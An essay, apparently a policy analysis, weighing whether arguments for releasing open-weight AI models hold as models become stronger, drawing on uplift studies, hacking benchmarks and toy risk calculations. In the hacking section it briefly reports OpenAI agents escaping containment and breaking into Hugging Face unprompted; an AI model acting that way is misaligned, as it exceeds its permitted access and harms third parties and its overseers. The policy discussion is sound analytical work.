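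Stout replied, "A commodity is not communism." Private suppliers can provide what economists call public goods, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. His example is Linux, a free operating system that does many of the same things as Windows and did not destroy investment in software. Google's Android and much of the cloud-computing industry run on Linux, and companies make money from the services they build on top of it.

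Lambert accepts more of Ball's reasoning but welcomes the outcome. He agrees that strong open models will reduce the profits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so slow investment. He thinks this gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and gives more people a say in how AI develops. He also doubts the effect is large enough to stop the two companies from being among the most valuable in the world.

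The weakness of the Linux comparison is cost. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that contributors to free software mainly give their time, whereas training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that if open developers have relied on distillation, closed companies have been paying part of the open developers' costs. Technology companies sometimes give a product away to increase demand for something else they sell, but Lambert observed that none has ever done so with a product costing a trillion dollars.

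Ball said every advocate of open models he had met conceded that governments would end up providing them. Stout clearly does not concede this, but the July signatories partly did when they asked for public help with computing power and training data. LeCun's Project Tapestry would divide the cost among institutions in many countries. Ball had told Lambert in March that he thought such a consortium would be a bad outcome, and called it "democratic socialism".

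Even so, a state that pays for an open model has less power than one that owns a closed model. It can decide what to train, but it cannot later take the weights away from its critics or stop them from altering their copies. The funding problem does not depend on models being weak either, and it will get worse if stronger models keep costing more to train.

### Strengthening defences instead of withholding models

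Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, but they argue for openness mainly because they think AI capabilities will spread whatever governments do. Their 2025 essay compares two policies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, limits who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open weights. Resilience prepares society to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as early-warning systems, better cyber defences and legal protection for whistleblowers.

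Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail because the methods for building capable models are widely known and the cost of using them keeps falling. Governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce nonproliferation, and a country that had relied on it would be badly prepared if a model leaked or an adversary learned to train its own.

In their 2026 essay, they argue that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very difficult to obtain, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that within a few months the public can get anything the leading companies have, through open models or paid access. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict both.

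They compare this with American attempts to control encryption software. Officials argued that encryption would help criminals hide from the police, limited its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The government later gave up these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some delays. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders useful time. They want stronger justification for rules that restrict people because of anticipated harm, burden toolmakers because of what criminals might do, or bypass the normal democratic process.

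Part of their case does assume slow progress, as the phrase "normal technology" suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the 2025 essay, Narayanan says that AI will transform society "over decades", because companies have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted this account as it applies to jobs but thought it did not justify their views on safety.

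They replied in the 2026 essay that their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. Slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal does not have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI.

Their argument about misuse has come to depend less on models being weak. In 2023, they called the evidence for biological and cyber risks "overstated" in AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* In 2025, they still argued, much as LeCun does, that information about biological weapons is already widely available online. By 2026, they accepted that AI may make such information easier to obtain and emphasized the later steps of an attack.

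Resilience can therefore be a sensible policy even if models are powerful, but its success still depends partly on the speed of progress. If dangerous capabilities reach the public within months, defences have to improve at a similar pace. The American government would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that its record on this kind of work is "underwhelming". A hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers would get little protection from a plan that relied on slower progress.

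Their critics can also question whether capabilities will inevitably spread, because open releases are one cause of that spread. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much one country's releases matter. Without any Chinese open models, the gap between open and closed models would have been at most 84 days longer (177 days instead of 93), assuming the best American open model did not benefit from Chinese work. This fits their view that restricting one group of developers delays the spread by only months. It is weaker evidence about a restriction covering every country, which Amodei thinks effective safety testing would require.

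Amodei also expects the measures he wants against chip exports and distillation to slow Chinese developers. Stout reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Ball and Lambert both doubt that distillation explains K3's quality. If they are right, stopping distillation would delay the next such model much less than Amodei hopes.

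The resilience argument can therefore survive strong models when the concern is misuse. However, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that open releases, which would help if AI is a normal technology, "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". By contrast, they described most measures for resilience as helpful however AI develops. They consider a catastrophe from losing control of a superintelligent AI very speculative, and they recommended that policymakers cautiously support open releases for now while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. They did not say in the recommendation which capability should prompt the change.

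## The critics' charge that the case expires as models improve

A critic of open release can grant that publishing today's weak models does little harm and still object that models are getting stronger. If releases are safe only because the models are weak, the case for releasing them expires once they are no longer weak. LeCun himself left room for this charge when he told TIME that future systems would be "a different story".

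Bengio wrote in July 2024 that open release "may plausibly currently be more beneficial than detrimental to safety", because academics needed open models for safety research and the systems of the day did not seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. He did not expect the second reason to last. He argued that nobody knows when AI will match human experts, but that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. A society that waits for dangerous models before deciding how to handle them may therefore act too late.

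Bengio also asked who should draw the line when the time comes, "CEOs of companies or democratically chosen governments?" In practice, companies have mostly drawn it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did so in 2025 with its open model gpt-oss. The company postponed the release for more safety tests, deliberately trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Users have since published hundreds of versions without the safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model without outside oversight and against a baseline that shifts as new models are released.

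Bengio asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. The comparison shows that some knowledge is too dangerous to share freely, but it is little help in deciding whether to release AI models openly. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory could use the sequence for good, whereas a strong general-purpose model could help millions of people do ordinary work and a few people carry out an attack.

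### Critics who support openness on conditions

Neither Bengio nor Amodei opposes open models in general. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk to AI safety researchers, said that his group builds on the leading open models and that openness helps to share power. He also fears that even if a few companies and countries learned to control superintelligent AI, they might use it to dominate everyone else. He objects to openness once models gain dangerous capabilities, because "it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them".

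In the July 2026 reply that Anthropic published, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". They are free apart from the computing power needed to run them, and they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes the weights, and thinks the most dangerous model may be one that it trains in secret. His second concern is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't reliably do what their developers intend. He says open models may make these dangers worse, but he wants tests to establish whether they do.

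Bengio and colleagues set a similar condition in their review of the evidence. They say the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite the review's claim about benefits and risk but leave out the condition. The omission matters because their own framework covers only open models close to the frontier, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

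Even someone who cared only about keeping models open would have reason to accept conditions, such as holding back the most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats better safeguards as a way to avoid a backlash and keep the benefits of open models.

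### A decision that nobody can reverse

Amodei's point that developers cannot withdraw published weights holds even if download sites cooperate. Bengio and colleagues explain that sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which puts it out of reach of many casual users. A determined user can still find a copy someone else has stored.

A developer therefore has to judge before release what other people will be able to do with the model for as long as copies survive. They may fine-tune it in better ways, connect it to new tools or run it on cheaper computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to assess how much harm an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so a release can also increase the danger from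 other developers' models.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter capability limits for open releases than for closed ones, because after an open release they will have little chance to address dangers that their tests missed.

The irreversibility of open releases is also a problem for the July 2026 letter published by Microsoft. Its signatories prefer "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" to an assumption that closed systems are safer. But if the harm is demonstrated by an attack with an open model, it is too late to withdraw that model. Their preference is easier to defend if the harm appears first in closed models, during the lag before open models catch up, which Lambert calls a "natural buffer".

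### Weighing the benefit against the risk

The dispute can be reduced to a simple test. Let B be the extra benefit of releasing a model openly and R the extra expected harm, both compared with offering the same model as a closed service. Open release is better when:

B > R

If the risk R covers only catastrophes, it equals the added probability of a catastrophe from open release multiplied by the harm it would cause. If models are weak, that probability is near zero, so even a modest benefit B justifies release. Critics argue that R grows as models improve until it exceeds B.

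The following table illustrates this with invented figures. The assumptions are that openness brings 100 units of benefit a year and that a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm. The last row adds another 950 units of benefit a year for preventing a dangerous concentration of power.

| Situation | Benefit (B) | Added probability of catastrophe per year | Added risk (R) | B minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
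| Weak model | 100 | 0.001% | 10 | +90 |
| Strong model | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | −900 |
| Strong model, counting avoided concentration of power | 1,050 | 0.1% | 1,000 | +50 |

Between the first and second rows, the benefit stays the same but the risk grows a hundred times larger. Open release stops being worthwhile when the added probability passes 0.01 per cent, or one chance in 10,000, a year. At that level, the model would still look harmless almost every year. Many years without a disaster would therefore not prove that R was smaller than B.

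In the third row, open release is better again, although the model is just as dangerous as in the second. The extra 950 units correspond to a 0.095 per cent yearly chance that closed models lead to a political disaster as costly as the catastrophe. The answer therefore depends on comparing two very small probabilities. If the added risk of catastrophe were 0.11 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, R would be 1,100 and closed release would be better. Nobody can estimate either danger that precisely, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that even the general size of the risk that open models add is unclear.

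The table also treats each year separately, as if a developer could change its mind every January. Since it can't, waiting may be better even when immediate release passes the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that its model belongs in the first row and a 5 per cent chance that it belongs in the second. Publishing now gives an average gain of 40.5 units a year:

0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 900 = 40.5

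Over ten years, this comes to 405 units. If the developer instead keeps the model closed for a year, learns which row it belongs in and publishes only if it is weak, the expected gain over the same ten years is much larger:

0.95 × 90 × 9 = 769.5

By waiting a year, the developer loses that year's benefit but avoids a mistake that it could never correct. Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something during the year, and it has much less value if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

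### How the case can survive strong models

If models do not stay weak, the case for openness can still survive in three ways. Defences might keep R low, the benefits of openness might grow as fast as R, or closed models might bring growing dangers of their own.

How well defences work depends partly on who gains from a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this mathematically. Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A state's intelligence agency may be able to steal a closed model or train its own, while volunteers who maintain free software cannot, so keeping the model closed may delay defenders more than the most capable attackers.

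Commey gives each group a rate, λ, at which its members find an adequate substitute if the developer withholds the model. The average wait is 1/λ years. The capability that an open release adds for the group after t years is:

usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

The second part of the formula is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives the attackers a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after a year and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more for the defenders.

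Other assumptions reverse this result. If λ is 0.2 for the attackers and 1.5 for the defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders. Amateur attackers are a further problem. They can neither steal nor train a model, so an open release gives them nearly the whole capability and could raise R a great deal even if it made no difference to a hostile state.

The same reasoning limits the value of giving defenders access before a public release. They gain a head start only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, Commey's formula gives defenders at most a one-in-nine chance of finishing first, however long the developer delays publication.

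The second possibility is that B grows along with R. A better model is worth more to the hospital that runs it on its own machines and to the company that builds a product on it. But in the invented example the risk grew a hundredfold, and B would have to rise from 100 to more than 1,000 to still outweigh it. B also counts only what openness adds. If a closed service could do the same work for the hospital, most of the model's improvement would not increase B.

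The third possibility is that closed models become more dangerous, mainly because they concentrate power but also because their weights could be stolen. Stolen weights are as hard to recover as published ones, and the thief gets them without the precautions a careful developer might take before a release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and say that some of the necessary improvements would take years. Better security would reduce this danger and so weaken the case for openness, while better defences against attack would strengthen it.

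Relying on a few open models is risky in the same way as relying on a few closed ones. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may depend on a small number of open models, so openness removes single points of failure only if people use a variety of them.

The size of the third effect also depends on the kind of closed release. If Bengio's proposal to give outsiders a say in AI companies worked, closed models would be less of a political threat, and many of the 950 units in the example would disappear. If it failed, the units would remain and might increase as models improved.

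Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over time, with later years counting for less, minus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Each policy scores highest under some assumptions.

Commey scored the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse by amateurs and in 38.2 per cent of cases in the highest quarter, as the critics would expect. But it was best less often as other quantities grew. Its share fell from 31.5 per cent when wider access brought the smallest benefits to 6.5 per cent when it brought the largest, and from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent as the possible harm from a failure in the closed system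 rose. Stronger collective defence raised the share of cases in which open weights with safeguards were best from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent.

These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Nobody has measured several of the most important inputs, including how long serious attackers need to find a substitute and how much harm would come from people who could act only because of a public release. The exercise shows that stronger models do not automatically make closed release better, but it cannot establish which policy is best for any real model.

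The critics are therefore right that arguments for openness expire if they put R near zero because models are weak, but they would be wrong to say that the whole case expires. Once models are strong, though, advocates can no longer assume that a release is safe, and each remaining argument depends on some other claim about the world. The table lists what each argument depends on.

| Argument for openness | Does it need weak models? | What it needs if models are strong |
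|---|---|---|
| Models only repeat public information | Yes | Nothing can rescue it once a model can work out dangerous things for itself |
| Attackers lack practical skill and materials | Partly | Controls on materials and equipment that work even when a model can teach the skills |
| Attackers lack chips | Mostly | Dangerous models that attackers can neither run nor rent |
| Restricting AI is like banning the printing press | Partly | A political danger from restriction that is greater than the harm a model could help people do |
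| Defenders need models as good as the attackers' | No | Defence that gains at least as much as attack from equal access |
| Open models trail closed ones, which gives people time to prepare | No | A lag long enough for defenders to finish their preparations |
| Capabilities will spread anyway, so society should build resilience | No | Defences that improve as quickly as capabilities spread |
| Many different AI assistants protect democracy | No | Open models good enough that people choose them, and a benefit larger than the added risk |
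| Open models keep power out of a few hands | No | Concentrated power that is more dangerous than widely available strong models, and developers who keep publishing |
| Closed models are single points of failure | No | Users who spread themselves over many independent open models |
| Open models are cheaper and give customers control of their data | No | Benefits that closed services or weaker open models cannot provide, and that exceed the added risk |
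| Outsiders can study open models and make AI safer | No | Research that controlled access to closed models would not allow, and that reduces risk by more than release adds |

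## What open models can do now

The weak-model premise combines three claims: language models are not generally as intelligent as people, they cannot produce new knowledge, and they add little to what a would-be attacker can already do. In his TIME interview, LeCun inferred the second claim from the first and the third from the second.

Of LeCun's three claims, only the one about attackers is about danger. The other two are his reasons for believing it, but that claim could be false even if both reasons are true.

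### Why a limited model can still help an attacker

LeCun has good evidence that models are not generally human-level. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that robots still struggle with household chores, although AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). The next month, after Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving, LeCun joked that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

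But an attacker who uses a model can already drive, and has hands and common sense. The model only has to supply what the attacker lacks. Suppose an attack takes four steps. An amateur has a 90 per cent chance of managing each of the first three and a 5 per cent chance of managing the last, which makes the chance of completing the attack:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 3.6 per cent

A narrow model that does not help with the first three steps but raises the chance of success at the last one to 50 per cent brings the overall chance to about 36 per cent, ten times what it was. A broader model that makes the first three steps certain but does not help with the last brings it only to 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model's general intelligence is a poor guide to how much it helps an attacker, which depends on whether the model is good at the step where attackers usually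 fail.

A model can help people learn without discovering anything new. A chemistry teacher may know only what is in the textbooks, yet students learn faster with a teacher than with the textbooks alone, because a teacher answers questions and notices mistakes.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the claim that models cannot invent

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt it in the summer of 2026. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

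Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had found every step valid.

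Nobody could have found this proof on Google, so LeCun's January 2024 statement that models "can't invent new things" is no longer true, at least in mathematics. He was talking about the models of that time, and by June 2026 he had made an exception for coding and mathematics.

Two objections to the proof's importance come from people who accept that Lean's checks succeeded. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months.

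*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge that partly supports this. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he directed Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In one step he credits to Claude, it proposed a way to imitate a tool from an older proof of a related result. The tool has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Claude suggested using a chain of about √X known transformations for a sum of length X.

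Marcus's objection is a good reason to doubt that Claude has human-level intelligence. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Claude could help an attacker, because an attacker would also guide the model. But Alpöge is an expert, which limits what we can learn about misuse from the proof. The proof shows that a model can help an expert do something experts had not managed before. That is relevant to a government's hacking unit, but it is little evidence of what a model can do for a beginner.

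De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. They think the AI proofs allow none of this. Mathematicians have reason to care about that, but a criminal can use a program that breaks into a bank's server without understanding why it works.

LeCun attributes the progress in mathematics and coding to automatic checking of the kind Lean does. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew the more alarming conclusion that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

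Hacking is easy to test because a program can find out in seconds whether an attempt to enter a computer worked. Laboratory work is much harder to test because somebody has to carry out the procedure by hand, wait days for the result and work out what went wrong. If ease of testing is what matters, models should become useful to hackers well before they become equally useful to people trying to make a biological weapon, and the evidence so far fits that pattern.

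The proof also came much earlier than forecasters had predicted. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the projected date for a solution was in the 2040s in July and 2035 shortly before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. An argument for openness that relies on what models will be unable to do next year depends on forecasts of this kind, which can be wrong by years.

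### Biological weapons: planning an attack

LeCun's evidence on biological weapons was the RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. In it, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 small teams of researchers to play attackers and write a plan. The scenarios included a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe and a private military company that wanted to prepare the ground for a conventional war.

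Four of the teams could use only the internet. The other 11 could also use one of two chatbots that were available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1, for a plan that could not work, to 9, for one with no visible flaws. They gave separate scores for the biology and for the practical side of the operation, and the study combined the two:

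viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations scores 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The score is lower because even excellent biology is no use if nobody could carry out the attack.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with a chatbot and those written without one. The chatbots gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what was already on the internet. The study is weaker evidence than LeCun suggested when he reported it as finding that models do not help. With only four teams in the comparison group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the researchers thought that differences in the teams' skills probably affected the scores much more than the chatbots did. They also said they had not measured how far the models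 were from being useful, and they recommended continued monitoring.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also noted that the teams only had to write a plan, so the study could not support a general conclusion about the risk of an attack. A model might improve a plan that the attackers still could not carry out, or it might not improve the plan but help a great deal when an experiment failed.

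### Biological weapons: working in a laboratory

A much larger trial in the summer of 2025 tested practical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

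The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Result | With AI and internet | Internet only |
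|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, completing all three tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The difference on that task narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions. People with AI also succeeded at the task about six days sooner on average.

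In the transcripts, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when participants asked for specific DNA sequences and chemicals, which may explain why AI did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

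So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could not rule out a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

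The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This partial progress matters because the trial stopped after eight weeks, while a real attacker could keep going and might eventually succeed.

This trial supports LeCun's view that practical skill is hard to get from a chatbot, and it is better evidence for him than the RAND study because it used models from two years later. The models also ran without the companies' safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous answers, so the trial is a reasonable guide to what an open model of the same ability could do.

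The result applies only to beginners using models from mid-2025. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that the students lacked, and may need help with the kind of problem a model can solve in text. Later models may also avoid the errors that the mid-2025 models made in DNA sequences.

Hong and colleagues say that earlier laboratory studies are rare and were either very short or limited to ten people or fewer. Most research has used tasks that people can do at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, gave ten people without a scientific background written questions about subjects such as virology, and 47 people with a technical background programming tasks in biology. Such tests can measure whether a model improves a novice's answers, but a novice with the right answer may still make mistakes in the lab, such as killing the cells.

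*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason to expect little harm from a modest improvement. Most people who have tried bioterrorism were bad at it. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, the median attack by a non-state group killed no one. Making such attackers twice as effective would add few deaths. The essay predicts that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which would give governments time to react. But it acknowledges that because bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing fast, there may be no intermediate attacks to warn them.

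### Hacking with open models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best open models, is already strong at hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training to make it less useful to criminals. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

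Even after Moonshot removed some knowledge as a precaution, the new model scored 48 points higher than the old one. The removal lowered its score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Anyone can download the new model and try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

A high test score does not prove that a model can break into a well-defended company, because testers give the model a limited problem and tell it that there is something to find. Reports of real attacks are therefore better evidence. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to models.

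The centre also said the attacks were not novel. AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

The attackers were using known methods, which is close to what LeCun would predict about novelty. The models still helped them, because an attack does not have to be new to do harm. Suppose a criminal has £10,000 to spend, each attempt costs £100, and 1 per cent of attempts succeed. The criminal can make 100 attempts and should expect one break-in. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to £5, the same money pays for 2,000 attempts, and the criminal should expect 20 break-ins using the same method.

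If better security cut the success rate in the invented example from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, the criminal would be back to one break-in. LeCun argued in Seoul that better safeguards can contain the risks from cyberattacks, as Jo reports, and the centre's remark about good practice supports him. But his argument requires organisations to improve their security, which they would have no new reason to do if models added little.

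The centre's report does not establish how much of the rise is due to open models. If criminals can buy stolen access to closed models, some of the attacks would have happened anyway, and the marginal risk from open release is smaller than the total increase. But a company can cut off stolen access to a closed model, while it cannot disable a copy of an open one.

Closed models have gone beyond the attacks the centre described. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own. Poor containment, which LeCun blamed, explains only how the agents got out. Breaking into another company's systems also took skill, and people who wanted to carry out such attacks could use a future open model with the same skill.

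### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon that might happen depends on the gap between open and closed models, and published estimates of that gap vary widely. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put it at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues in *Beyond the Binary*. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years, but does not explain how it got that number. Raschka's figure for December 2026 was 93 days.

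Epoch AI's estimate and Raschka's differ partly because they were made two years apart and partly because they are based on different measures. Epoch AI's range shows how much the gap can vary from one ability to another. Raschka used a single score that combines many abilities, the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. An open model could match closed ones in coding, be a year behind in biology, and still look about three months behind overall. When judging danger, the gap in the dangerous ability matters more than the average gap.

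Another way to measure the gap is to compare scores on the same day. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues put the best open models about 15 per cent below closed ones in performance. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The lag is roughly three months if closed models improve by 5 per cent a month, but more than a year if they improve by 1 per cent a month.

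The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured. Counting back 93 days from 3 December gives about 1 September as the date a closed model first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, when the gap was only about 64 days. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. An estimate made just after a major open release will therefore be much smaller than one made just before.

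These comparisons exclude unreleased models, such as the research version of Claude that made the first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The gap between open models and the best existing models is therefore longer than the published figures, but outsiders cannot measure it.

Even a rough estimate of the gap affects how reassuring the laboratory trial is. Its participants finished in August 2025, and on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from about a year later. The index does not measure how well a model can guide a beginner through an experiment, so the newer models may be no better at that. But the trial tested weaker models than people can now download, so its result does not necessarily apply to the newer ones.

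The gap also limits how long anyone can dismiss the Riemann proof as a closed model's achievement. If open models stay about 93 days behind closed ones, then by late February 2027 an open model will match the general ability of the closed models on sale on 20 November 2026. That would not guarantee another such proof, because the Riemann proof also took an exceptional mathematician and possibly a model that Anthropic had not released.

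## Whether rules on use are enough when models are strong

Governments worried about open models helping criminals can either restrict the models or go after the criminals. LeCun wants them to leave the models alone. In a 2023 post reported by The Decoder, he backed regulating products but said that calls to regulate research and development imply that the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

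His position does not obviously depend on models staying weak, since fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a typewriter or a superhuman AI. But a law against fraud protects people only if the authorities can find and punish fraudsters, or if the threat of punishment deters them.

### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor made the case for focusing on use in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024). They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, while the harm comes from the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could therefore prevent a model from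 writing phishing emails only if it couldn't write emails at all.

They gave a similar example about propaganda. Research they cite found that true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly honest model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They make exceptions for outputs that are a problem however they are used, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

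Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email providers, for example, have spent about two decades improving scanners and lists of malicious addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

The same open model can help with homework, summarise medical records and draft advertisements. Existing law covers many of these uses. A single safety standard for the model would probably be too strict for homework or too lax for medicine, whereas medical regulators already know what to require of a hospital.

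Advocates of openness also fear that making developers responsible for other people's acts would end open release. California's Senate Bill 1047, which LeCun opposed, shows why. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. That duty extended to modified versions, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Few people who alter an open model spend that much, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost all modified versions. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered large models whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting.

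The fear was exaggerated for harmless models. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and a developer that had tested its model after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, could have cited the results as evidence of that care. The developer of a dangerous model would have had more trouble, which was the bill's purpose.

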